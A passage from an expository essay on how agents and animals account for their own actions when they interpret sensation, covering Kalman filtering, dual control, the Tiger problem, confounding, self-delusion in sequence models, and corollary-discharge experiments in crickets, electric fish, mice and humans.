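The objection is right that we learn almost nothing about a machine from the fact that some interpretation of it exists. Particular interpretations are more informative because they can fail. The Calm and Alert controller has no consistent interpretation as an agent that understands its own starting surge, and that is a fact about how it works. An interpretation is also more informative when it is simpler than the machine. The all-purpose POMDP has as many hidden states as the machine has internal states, so it saves an observer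 no effort. If a controller with a thousand internal states had a consistent interpretation with two hidden states, "free" and "stalled", an engineer would learn a good deal from it.

Some boundaries between agent and world are also better than others. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) prove that any random process with two parts can be divided into a perceiving side and an acted-on side. How well this division describes perception and action varies with the process's integrated information, which is roughly a measure of how much the whole does beyond what its parts do separately.

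Where an experimenter draws the line between agent and world can affect a result. When Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv erased their simulated agent's memory, information about the memory's old contents survived in the agent's position on the grid. If they had counted position as part of the agent and erased that too, this record would have been lost.

Redrawing the line between agent and world can change the standard for judging an agent, even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers programs that shrink a video game's screen image before a neural network uses it. The shrinking can count as part of the game or part of the player. Such a program runs the same way in either case, but the values it is supposed to learn are different.

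A minimal example from the same paper has two equally common situations and a single available action, which earns a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The program can represent only one estimate for both, 0.5. If the situations count as different states of the environment, the mean squared error is 0.25, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. If the program's inability to tell them apart counts as part of the environment, there is only one state, the estimate is exact, and the same theorem guarantees 0.5. The program's actual average reward is 0.5 under either description. Jiang removes the discrepancy with a proof that refers to states only through the program's own estimates, averaged over data it could naturally collect.

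The same problem can arise with the stalled motor. Suppose one step in the robot's software discards the start command and passes only the current reading to an alarm rule. A missed stall carries a penalty of 10 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. With one start in every ten steps and the original stall figures, the best rule that uses only the reading sounds the alarm whenever the reading is high, and its average penalty is about 0.116 per step. The best rule that also uses the command ignores high readings at a start, which lowers the average to about 0.047. A robot that uses the first rule is optimal if the discarding step belongs to the environment, but if the step belongs to the agent, the robot's penalty is about two and a half times what it could be. The penalty is the same under either description, and the designer can reduce it only by passing the start command to the alarm rule.

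## When an agent's own actions distort what it infers and learns

The robot in the last example did worse because it discarded its start command, but some agents can leave their own behaviour out of their perception without doing worse. Whether an agent can do this depends on how its actions affect its sensors, and on whether it already has a correct model of the world or still has to learn one.

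### A command that shifts the estimate but not the uncertainty

Suppose a robot moves along a straight track. A command u moves it by u metres, plus a random slip with variance Q, and a sensor then reports the new position with noise of variance R. Both kinds of noise are Gaussian, and the robot knows Q and R. If its belief before the move has mean m and variance P, a Kalman filter computes:

- the predicted mean, m + u;
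- the predicted variance, P⁻ = P + Q;
- the gain, K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R);
- the new mean after reading y, (m + u) + K(y − m − u);
- the new variance, (1 − K)P⁻.

The command u appears in both means but not in the gain or either variance, so before it sets off, the robot could calculate how uncertain it will be at every future step, whatever route it takes.

It still has to remember the command to know where it is. If P⁻ and R are both 1, K is 0.5, and a robot that moves 2 metres but leaves u out of the calculation will place itself 1 metre short on average. It will also report a variance of 0.5, the same as a robot that included u, so it can't detect the mistake from its estimate and variance.

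Because commands do not affect the variance, engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately. Suppose the controller must minimize a quadratic function, such as the robot's squared distance from a target plus its squared effort. The best controller then treats the estimate as if it were the exact state. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It is a special case of the separation principle, which *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) defines as the property that the best command depends on past readings only through the estimate. Proving the principle took some care. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), some early treatments overlooked that a nonlinear controller can make the signals in the loop non-Gaussian.

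The control theorist Feldbaum studied problems in which a controller's commands affect its uncertainty about the system. The controller must then both steer the system and probe it to learn more, which Feldbaum called dual control. A command has a dual effect if it changes both the state and how well the controller can estimate that state.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, argued that for systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if commands have no effect on the error variance. Almost fifty years later, Derpich and Yüksel showed that the "only if" part is false. In their counterexample, the controller learns nothing at the first step, and at the second it learns only whether the state is above or below zero. Its first estimate is zero,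 so the certainty-equivalent command is also zero. Any other command would push the likely states to one side of zero and make the next observation less informative. Commands therefore do affect the uncertainty, but the certainty-equivalent command happens to be the most informative one.

### When moving makes the sensor worse

Now suppose that the robot's sensor shakes when the robot moves, and that the predicted variance is 1. A reading taken at rest has a noise variance of 1 and reduces the variance of the robot's estimate to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If movement raises the noise variance to 5, the reading reduces the variance of the estimate only to 5 / (1 + 5) ≈ 0.83.

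The filter now has to use the command to compute its gain as well as its mean. The right gain for a moving robot is 1/6. If the filter keeps using 0.5, its actual error variance is 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 5 = 1.5, although it reports 0.5. Ignoring the sensor would be better, because the variance would stay at 1.

Designing the estimator and controller separately also fails. If the robot's next task is to reach for an object, and its penalty is the square of its error, the expected penalty is 0.5 after a reading at rest and 0.83 after one on the move. The robot should therefore stand still for the reading if the lost time adds no more than 0.33 to the penalty. A controller that treats the estimate as the truth ignores the variance, so it cannot account for this benefit of standing still.

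Earlier work showed that active-inference agents lose their drive to gather information when their models are linear and Gaussian, because every action is then equally informative. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) makes the noise depend on the agent's position x, with variance 1 + x², so the sensor gets worse as the agent moves away from zero. With a predicted variance of 2, an agent that stays at 0 can expect to gain about 0.55 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while one that moves to 2 can expect about 0.17, so the agent again has a reason to prefer one action over the other. The calculation is approximate because the filter evaluates the noise only at the predicted position.

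In Corva's model, the action affects the noise only through the state. Counting the body as part of the world, as Ay's group does, therefore makes the sensor model correct but does not restore certainty equivalence. A robot whose world state includes its wheel speed must still consider how each command will affect the noise in its next reading.

### The tiger behind the door

In the Tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, a well-known test problem, the agent knows its model, but its actions determine whether a reading is informative. The agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

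After every action, including opening a door, the agent observes either "tiger on the left" or "tiger on the right". The observation is 85% reliable after listening, but after opening a door each observation has probability 0.5 wherever the tiger is. The observation function O(s′, a, o) therefore depends on the action a here.

An agent's belief depends only on how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. For example, if it has heard "left" twice more than "right", the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is then 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 ≈ 6.7.

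| Lead for one side | Chance that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97% | +6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 |

An agent that treated its best guess as certain would open a door after listening once and lose 6.5 on average. When the task has no fixed end, the best plan is to listen until the agent has heard one side two more times than the other. This takes about 2.7 listens on average, so a round earns about 4.0, which is 6.7 from opening the door minus 2.7 for listening. If listening were only 65% reliable, the agent would need a difference of five.

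Another agent follows the same plan but ignores its action when it interprets an observation. It treats the meaningless sound after opening a door as if it came from listening, so it begins the next round with a false lead of one. If the next real sound agrees, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, when it should be 85% sure. About 59% of its later rounds end on a real lead of only one, and the rest on a real lead of three. Including the penalty for listening, it loses about 2.3 per round instead of earning 4.0, even though its model of listening is exactly right.

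The correct plan needs very little memory. Kaelbling and colleagues draw it as a small graph in which the agent moves from one node to another after each observation. After the agent opens a door, both possible observations lead back to the starting node, so the plan ignores which one occurred. This gating discards no useful information here.

Lauri and colleagues also use the Tiger problem to explain POMDP algorithms, though they note that it lacks the meaningful dynamics of most robot tasks. The tiger never moves while the agent listens, and the agent knows all the probabilities in advance.

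### An agent that brakes only on wet roads

An agent that has to learn its model from experience has a further problem, because its own habits determine what experience it gets. Imagine a self-driving car that brakes whenever its camera shows a wet road and never otherwise. A quarter of the roads are wet, and the chances of a skid are:

| | Braking | Not braking |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 20% | 40% |
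| Dry road | 1% | 2% |

Braking halves the risk of a skid on either surface, but the car has always braked on wet roads and never on dry ones. In its records, skids are ten times as common with braking as without. Wetness is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, and it influences the action only because of the car's own policy.

The car needs the probability that it would skid if something applied the brake regardless of the road. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this interventional probability with a do-operator, as p(skid | do(brake)). Here it is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%.

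| Chance of a skid | Braking | Not braking |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, if the car always follows its rule | 20% | 2% |
| Observed, if it breaks its rule one time in 20 | 17.4% | 2.7% |
| Interventional | 5.75% | 11.5% |

In the second row, the car has tried both actions on both surfaces, but the simple averages are still misleading because it brakes mostly on wet roads.

Ay and Zahedi show how an agent can correct for this using only its own variables. Their Proposition 2 states that

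p(s | do(a)) = Σ_c p(s | c, a) · p(c)

where s is the next sensor reading, c the controller state and p(s | c, a) the agent's world model. The proof relies on the fact that the past can influence the action only through the controller state. If one looks only at occasions when the controller was in the same state, the choice of action is unrelated to anything hidden in the world, and any remaining difference in the readings is an effect of the action. The agent then averages over controller states according to how often each occurs.

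For the car, the controller states are "looks wet" and "looks dry". If the car breaks its rule one time in 20, it can estimate all four entries in the first table, and the formula gives the correct 5.75% and 11.5%. If it never breaks its rule, it has no data on braking when the road looks dry, and p(s | c, a) is undefined for that case. The proposition therefore requires every combination of events to have positive probability, so the agent must sometimes try every action in every memory state.

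The formula holds even if the camera sometimes mistakes a wet road for a dry one, because the car acts only on what the camera shows. It fails if something else influences the action, such as a passenger who notices puddles and presses the brake.

The proposition also holds if we add the arrow that Ay and Zahedi left out of their diagram. If the skid sensor reacted directly to the brake, p(s | c, a) would include that reaction and the same proof would work. But the agent must have a record of each action, and their memory update does not provide one when actions are random.

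However, Ay and Zahedi's proof that the world model is independent of the agent's policy covers only a single step and keeps the distribution of histories fixed, so the result may not hold after a lasting change of policy. If the car began to drive faster in general, it would get the same camera image at a higher speed, and its old estimates would be wrong.

### Learning a model while using it for control

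Engineers call learning a model of a system from data system identification, and a controller that is running at the same time can make it impossible. Suppose a system follows

x′ = ax + bu + noise

and its controller always sends u = −kx. Substituting this gives x′ = (a − bk)x + noise, so the data reveal only the value of a − bk. With k = 1, a system with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with a = 1.4 and b = 1, since both give 0.4. If the controller were switched off, x would shrink by 10% per step in the first system and grow by 40% in the second, but no amount of data from normal operation would tell them apart.

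This is the same problem as the car's, because the controller never tries two commands in the same state. Adding a small random amount to u or changing k would solve it. With k = 0.8, the two systems give 0.5 and 0.6. An agent that makes no such changes may never discover its mistake. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models agents that are unsure how their actions affect the world, gives an example of an agent that stays deluded forever because the evidence its actions produce fits its false beliefs perfectly.

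Experimenting can worsen an agent's short-term performance, so the agent has to decide how much to experiment. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a two-step problem of this kind. The state x starts at 0 and follows x′ = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + noise, where u is the controller's command. The controller is penalized for large states and large commands. It knows every parameter except b, which in one case has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5.

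A certainty-equivalent controller treats b as equal to its mean, 0, and so acts as if its commands have no effect. Its first command is therefore 0, which gives no information about b, so its second command is also 0. Its average cost over 10,000 runs was 24.10. The best first command, 1.67, reduced the average cost to 17.60. That command is as likely to push the state the wrong way as the right way, but the controller can use the result to choose its next command.

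In another case, the controller started with a rough estimate of b, with a mean of −0.5, and the best first command was 1.63, smaller than the certainty-equivalent command of 2.53. When b is uncertain, a larger command makes the next state more uncertain. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this effect caution, and it works against probing.

An agent's actions can affect what it learns without giving it any reason to experiment. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study an agent that issues a command u and observes y = θu + e, where θ is unknown and the noise e has variance 1. If the agent's estimate of θ has variance P, the variance after one observation is P / (1 + Pu²). When the variance starts at 1, it stays there after a command of 0, but falls to 0.5 after a command of 1 and to 0.2 after a command of 2.

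Whether this matters depends on J(m, P), the cost the agent expects to pay in later steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the choice of u has no effect on the expected future cost exactly when J satisfies a heat equation, the equation that describes how heat spreads:

∂J/∂P = ½ · ∂²J/∂m²

For example, J = m² + P satisfies the condition, since both sides equal 1. This J is the expected value of θ², which the agent cannot change by learning about θ. If J = P, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the agent gains by reducing its uncertainty. The result concerns a single decision, and Wang and colleagues do not establish when the condition holds at every step of a longer problem.

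### Treating one's own choices as evidence

Ay and Zahedi's agent learns from its own actions and has the information each one was based on, but an agent that learns by watching an expert may lack the information the expert acted on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can lead to wrong inferences when a sequence model, a program that learns to predict the next item in a series, starts to act for itself.

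In the smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model that watches many such episodes, without seeing where the prize is beforehand, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, as its predictions suggest, and then treats that choice as if the expert had made it. Whichever box it picks, it predicts a prize with probability 1. The correct probability is 1/2, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

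Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o its result. The two ways of updating a belief about θ are:

- conditioning on the action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a);
- treating the action as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. It should be included in the calculation when the expert chose the action, but not when the model did. A POMDP's belief update contains no such factor, because T and O are conditioned on the action. Ortega and colleagues point out that standard control methods therefore need no special precaution to avoid treating the agent's own actions as evidence about θ.

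They also tested both updates on a choice between five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model tries machine 3 and conditions on its own choice, the choice alone multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Getting no payout multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, so the odds double even though the machine didn't pay out. The interventional update leaves out the factor of 6, so the odds fall to a third of what they were.

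Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model soon settled on one machine in each run, and in two runs it was a wrong one. With the interventional update, the model tried more machines early on and chose the best one in at least eight of the last ten rounds of every run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the results differ.

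This adds a requirement to the view that an agent must keep track of its commands. The deluded model has a complete record of its actions, but it doesn't distinguish those it chose itself from those chosen by someone better informed. Ortega and colleagues compare the interventional update to an animal's efference copy.

Self-delusion does not arise if the model can observe everything the expert's choice depends on. In the box example, a model that observed the prize would make the same predictions with either update. The problem is smaller if the observations reveal most of the hidden information.

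Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching. At each step the model predicts what the expert would do and then takes an action of its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what the right action would have been, and training adjusts the model's prediction towards it. The expert has to be available throughout training, because recordings cannot show what would have happened after an action the expert did not take. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

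### Expecting one's future self to play badly

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related error, predictor-policy incoherence, in which an agent is mistaken about its own future actions. This error can affect a Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns from recorded games and then plays by predicting what a player would do in a game they won.

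Their example is a game of three rounds in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability 1/2 whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. Suppose the model learns from recorded players who chose at random. Those who started with a diamond had only a 1/4 chance of choosing two more, so most of the winners had started with a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times in three. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would go on to choose two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did. The model usually avoids the best opening because the recorded players usually failed to follow it with two more diamonds.

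This model wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, compared with 3/8 for the random players. Retraining it on its own winning games helps, because it raises the share of games that start with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2. A second round raises the share to 2/3, and a third to 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states, actions and steps, provided that the original players sometimes took each action in every state. Ay and Zahedi's proposition needs much the same condition.

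They tested retraining on both kinds of error. For self-delusion, they used a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were always the same and the last five varied, and the recorded experts knew the whole code. A small transformer trained on the experts' games tended to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last switches, although it had only guessed the last five digits. Retraining it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, reduced the measured gap between its predictions of success and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

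The experiment on predictor-policy incoherence used a model trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. The model played against an opponent that moved at random, choosing its own moves by imitating winners. It was then retrained twice on its own games. The results are averages over four repetitions, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| | Score when moving first | Score when moving second | Incoherence when moving first | Incoherence when moving second |
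|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The incoherence measure compares the model's choices when it imitates winners with its choices when it imitates players in general. It fell after the first round and rose again after the second, even though the scores did not get worse. The rise is consistent with the theory, which predicts that incoherence disappears only in the limit, but the experiment does not show that reduced incoherence caused the higher scores.

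Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same two errors affect language models. If a model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper, it may then treat that guess as evidence that Maxwell did. Developers already train language models further on the models' own output, and Douglas and colleagues argue that this use of their own output may be one reason the training makes them more capable. They experimented only with small networks and simple games, and left tests on full-scale language models to later work.

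## What experiments on animals show about self-generated sensation

Only experiments can show whether nervous systems use motor commands to interpret sensation, and many experiments leave the question open. When a neuron responds less during movement, the signal that reduces its response may come from the motor system or from sensors in the muscles and skin, which detect the movement once it is under way. An animal that relied on such sensors would fit the scheme of Ay's group, in which a controller gets information about its motors only through sensors.

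According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, some optic fibres in crayfish stop responding to moving images while the animal moves its eyes. They also stop responding when an experimenter moves the eyes, so feedback from the eyes, rather than the animal's motor command, could explain both results. Physiologists can rule out feedback in two ways. They can look for a change that begins before the movement does, as in part of the macaque midbrain, where activity drops just before the eyes move in total darkness. Or they can block the movement and record the commands the animal still sends to its muscles, which leaves no feedback to explain the result.

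A signal from the motor system could affect sensation in several ways. *Suppressing sensation during action across species and sensory modalities* (Kilteni, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms. Reafference attenuation is precisely timed and reduces the response to the expected result of a movement, which makes unexpected events easier to detect. Sensory gating is broader and often less selective, and it also reduces responses to events in the outside world. Telling them apart requires testing how the moving animal responds to something it did not cause or expect. Even if this test shows reafference attenuation, the attenuation could come from either cancellation or full Bayesian conditioning.

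### A single neuron in the cricket

A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together, and the song exceeds 100 decibels at the source. The cricket's ears are on its front legs, so it is fully exposed to the noise.

In their early experiments, James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig removed one of a cricket's forewings, so that it made the movements of singing without producing sound. Its auditory neurons still received inhibition in time with the movements. They then cut the motor and sensory nerves, sparing only the auditory ones. The cricket could no longer move or feel its wings, but the stump of the wing nerve still carried the rhythm of the song. The inhibition stayed in time with that rhythm, so it must have come from the motor system.

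Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, traced the inhibition of a cricket's auditory neurons during singing to a single neuron, which plays no part in producing the song. When they activated this neuron, the auditory neurons responded less, and when they silenced it during singing, the inhibition disappeared. The neuron runs the length of the cricket's nervous system and, according to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing*, connects directly to neurons of the auditory pathway.

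Crickets also have hairs at the rear that detect air moved by an approaching predator, and their own wings stir the air when they sing. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, recorded from the escape pathway connected to these hairs while crickets produced the motor commands for singing without moving. Two large neurons in the pathway received inhibition strictly in phase with those commands.

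This is strong evidence that an animal can use its commands directly, without first sensing what its body is doing. It is still compatible with Ay and Zahedi's diagram, because the whole pathway lies inside the nervous system and can count as part of the controller. As far as these experiments show, the cricket uses gating, much like the timer in the motor-driver chip. The inhibition follows the beat of the song, so it should ease between sounds, and singing crickets do respond to outside sounds.

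### Three uses of one command in electric fish

Mormyrids, a family of African fish, produce brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. They use the pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects, which distort the pulses' electric field. They can also detect the much weaker fields of their prey. Each of these abilities has its own receptors and brain pathway, and the command to produce a pulse affects each pathway differently.

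| Receptors | What the fish detects with them | Effect of the pulse command |
|---|---|---|
| Knollenorgans | Pulses from other fish | Blocks responses for a short time after the fish's own pulse |
| Mormyromasts | Objects that distort its own pulse | Strengthens responses 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command |
| Ampullary receptors | Weak fields of prey | Subtracts a learned prediction |

The fish are convenient to study because the drug curare stops the electric organ from discharging while the brain keeps sending it commands. Experimenters can record each command from outside the fish and supply an artificial pulse of any shape at any time.

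Gating would work badly for the ampullary receptors, because each pulse disturbs them for about 100 milliseconds and the fish would miss its prey during that time. In 1981, Curtis Bell delivered an artificial pulse after each command and recorded from neurons in the pathway. They responded strongly at first, then less and less. When Bell stopped the pulses, the neurons began responding to the command alone, with a response that looked like the original turned upside down and gradually faded.

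A simple learning rule reproduces all three stages. Let r(t) be a neuron's response to the pulse at time t after the command, and n(t) the contribution of the command itself, which starts at zero. After each command, n changes by a small fraction η of the total response:

n(t) ← n(t) − η [r(t) + n(t)]

The total response is multiplied by 1 − η with each pulse. If η is 0.1, about 12% of it remains after 20 pulses, and n is close to −r. If the pulses then stop, r becomes zero, leaving only the inverted image n, which the same rule shrinks back towards zero.

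Bell and colleagues later found a mechanism of this kind in the connections between cells. Fibres carry the command signal to the neurons at a range of delays. A connection weakens if the fibre's input arrives just before the neuron fires a certain type of spike, and strengthens if the input arrives after it. Inputs that coincide with the excitation from the pulse therefore lose their effect.

The ampullary pathway is the best evidence for von Holst's subtraction, including its requirement that the prediction stay up to date. But the rule above learns only the average response to a pulse, and conditioning would also require learning how much the response varies. The fish as a whole does more than subtract, since it treats the same pulse as noise in two pathways and as evidence in another.

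A prediction also has to arrive at the right time. A fish's pulse lengthens with age and testosterone, and its length varies between species. WashU's *New research reveals how brains update their predictions* describes how Martin Jarzyna and Bruce Carlson (2026) looked for where the brain compensates for these differences. They compared fish with short and long pulses, including hormone-treated fish, and in individual fish they recorded from every stage of the command's route to the sensory areas. For all three kinds of difference, the shift in timing first appeared in the same small group of neurons. These neurons feed the pathways for communication, for sensing and for producing the pulses, so one adjustment can keep all three synchronized. Jarzyna and Carlson do not yet know what changes inside the neurons.

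### Active and passive head movements

The balance organs of the inner ear respond to a head movement whether or not the animal makes it itself. But in primates, neurons in the vestibular nucleus, which receives signals from these organs, respond less to active movements than to passive ones. This lets the reflexes that steady the head and body respond to a stumble without opposing every deliberate turn of the head. In *Predictive sensing*, Cullen and Brooks regard this combining of motor and sensory signals as a general feature of sensory processing that also lets the brain keep recalibrating the relation between the two.

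The comparison is evidence against the idea that the balance sense is simply gated whenever the head moves, since the head moves in both cases. It does not alone show that the command is responsible, because an active turn also produces its own pattern of signals from the neck muscles.

*Parallel processing streams for motor output and sensory prediction during action preparation* notes that earlier studies found no attenuation when subjects moved their own heads by turning a steering wheel, and concludes that being able to predict a sensation from one's commands is not enough to weaken it. An agent with a correct model of the steering wheel would have predicted the motion as well as if it had used its neck. Either the subjects had not learned such a model, or these neurons use only predictions about the body's natural way of moving.

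### Mice that learn the sound of their own footsteps

schip666's runner ignores each footfall but notices the telephone pole. Schneider, Sundararajan and Mooney (2018), in *A cortical filter that learns to suppress the acoustic consequences of movement*, tested almost exactly this in mice. They held a mouse's head still on a treadmill that played short tones at about the rate of its footsteps, speeding up as the mouse ran faster. The real footsteps were barely audible, so the experimenters could decide what running sounded like.

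After about a week, the footstep tone produced almost no response in the auditory cortex while the mouse was running. Tones an octave or more away were only moderately weaker, as they are in untrained mice. At rest, the neurons responded equally well to all of these tones, so the mice had not simply grown used to one of them. The experimenters also tried other schedules:

- Some mice heard the tone only while resting. They showed no extra suppression of it, either at rest or while running.
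- Others heard it whenever they ran, but at a fixed rate of about two per second. They showed no extra suppression either.
- One hour of tones that followed the mouse's speed, between 1,000 and 3,000 of them, was not enough to produce the effect.

The fixed-rate schedule is the most informative because mice could have learned to ignore its tone whenever they ran, but did not. They learned to ignore a sound only when its timing depended on how they moved.

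Schneider and colleagues also found a likely route for the signal. When they stimulated the secondary motor cortex, inhibitory neurons in the auditory cortex became active, especially those that responded to the footstep tone. This preference was weak in untrained mice.

To find out whether the filter helps a mouse to hear, researchers trained mice to report two tones, A and B, two octaves apart. At first the mice found both tones harder to hear when running than at rest. They then spent about a week on a treadmill that played A as the sound of their footsteps. Afterwards, running still made A harder to detect, but it no longer made B harder to detect.

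In a related experiment, Audette, from Schneider's laboratory at New York University, taught mice to expect a tone when they made a simple forelimb movement. Suppression was again strongest for the expected tone, and it was specific to the time of the movement. It did not depend on whether the tone was relevant to the mouse's behaviour or associated with a reward.

Much of the effect of running on a mouse's hearing is less specific. The untrained mice also heard poorly while running, and in the auditory thalamus, the relay just before the cortex, running reduced responses to all frequencies about equally, even after training. Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Stop and listen*, on earlier work from Mooney's laboratory, reports that about half of the suppression during movement arises within the auditory cortex itself. A more recent study, *Locomotion-induced neural activity independent of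 auditory feedback in the mouse inferior colliculus*, found that even in deafened mice, running raised activity in some neurons of the auditory midbrain and lowered it in others. The change often began before the movement, though part of it came later, from feedback. A mouse's hearing therefore seems to use both a record of its motor commands and information from its body.

It is harder to tell whether the learned filter subtracts a prediction or conditions on the action. A mouse may miss an outside sound resembling its own footsteps because its filter is crude, or because such a sound is poor evidence of anything outside. Conditioning would at least require neurons to combine what the mouse hears with how it is moving. *Auditory cortex ensembles jointly encode sound and locomotion speed* (2023) reports that groups of neurons in the auditory cortex carry both kinds of information, and that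 running mice need this area in order to respond to a tone that signals water.

### Pressing on one's own finger

People judge their own touch to be weaker than the same touch from someone else. In the usual experiment, a motor presses on one of the participant's index fingers, and the participant then tries to reproduce the force. Participants use too much force when they press directly with the other index finger, but come much closer when they control the motor with a slider.

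Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, reanalysed several such experiments and added 93 new participants to one of them. Participants in this enlarged group pressed, on average, 1.61 times as hard directly as with the slider. A direct press therefore felt about 38% weaker (1 / 1.61 ≈ 0.62). A model in which attenuation removes a fixed fraction of the force fitted the data much better than one in which it removes a fixed amount.

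Valè and colleagues call this attenuation divisive, but it is also compatible with von Holst's subtraction if the nervous system subtracts only part of its prediction. If the sensation and an accurate prediction of it are both s, subtracting 38% of the prediction leaves 0.62s.

The participant's pressing finger also works harder in the direct condition, so activity in one hand might dull sensation in the other. To test this gating explanation, Valè and colleagues used an experiment with 16 people in which a machine halved, preserved or doubled the force before passing it to the other finger. The table shows how hard a participant had to press to produce 2 newtons on that finger, and the estimated attenuation factor.

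| Force passed on | Press needed for 2 newtons | Attenuation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 newtons | 1.175 |
| All | 2 newtons | 1.204 |
| Double | 1 newton | 1.191 |

The effort varied fourfold, but the attenuation hardly changed. Valè and colleagues conclude that attenuation depends on the force the participant expects to feel and not on activity in the other hand. The estimates are too uncertain to settle this, because the 95% interval for the difference between the "half" and "double" conditions runs from −0.176 to 0.147, while the whole effect is about 0.19. The experiment rules out attenuation that rises in proportion to effort, but not a moderate influence of gating.

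Participants' presses also varied more from trial to trial in the direct condition, even when Valè and colleagues compared presses of the same average strength. Suppose that the sensation and the prediction each have a noise variance of 1, and that their errors are independent. An ideal observer estimating the total force on the finger would average the two, which lowers the variance to 0.5, whereas subtracting one from the other raises it to 2. The extra variability therefore suggests that what people feel is closer to a partly cancelled signal than to a best estimate of the force.

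A nervous system could do both for different purposes and reserve the best estimate for controlling movement, as in Wolpert and colleagues' account of arm movements in the dark. In three experiments by Job and Kilteni (2023), action weakened rather than enhanced the perception of predicted touch.

### Following a moving dot

When you follow a moving object with your eyes, the background sweeps across your retina in the opposite direction. This motion should trigger the same kind of reflex that the stripes triggered in Mittelstaedt's fly, and pull your eyes off the object. In *Multiple mechanisms of response suppression to self-induced sensation during pursuit eye movements*, Bachtoula, Ellul Miraval and colleagues (2025) measured how people suppress this reflex. Twelve participants, three of whom also co-wrote the paper, followed a dot across a striped background that sometimes jumped for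 about a tenth of a second.

When the background jumped in the same direction as the dot, the participants' eyes sped up, and they did so more strongly if the stripes had higher contrast. When it jumped the opposite way, adding to the motion their own eyes were causing, the response was weaker. It also fell as the contrast rose above 8%, and nearly vanished at 64%. The researchers could fit this pattern only by adding a factor to the standard formula for responses to contrast:

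R(c) = R_max · cⁿ / (cⁿ + c₅₀ⁿ) · (1 − c)ˢ

Here c is the contrast, from 0 to 1, R_max is the largest response without suppression, c₅₀ is the contrast that gives half of R_max, and n sets how steeply the response rises. The new factor, (1 − c)ˢ, reduces the response to strong signals. With the values that Bachtoula and colleagues fitted to the group, the response to a jump against the dot's direction is roughly 0.9 degrees per second at 8% contrast and almost zero at 64%. The response to a jump in the dot's direction is about 2.6 degrees per second at 8% contrast and 3.3 at 64%.

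Neither simple subtraction nor a uniform gate would produce this difference between directions. If the brain subtracted the expected motion and treated the remainder the same way in every direction, equal jumps in opposite directions would produce equal responses. A uniform gate would also weaken both equally. For 9 of the 12 participants, the best model combined lower sensitivity to contrast with the extra suppression of strong signals. Bachtoula and colleagues suggest that the suppression may be an adaptation to natural scenes, in which large backgrounds rarely have very low contrast. Strong motion against the direction of gaze would then usually be caused by the viewer's own movement. This explanation resembles Bayesian conditioning, but they did not test a Bayesian model.

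### Suppression that ignores the prediction

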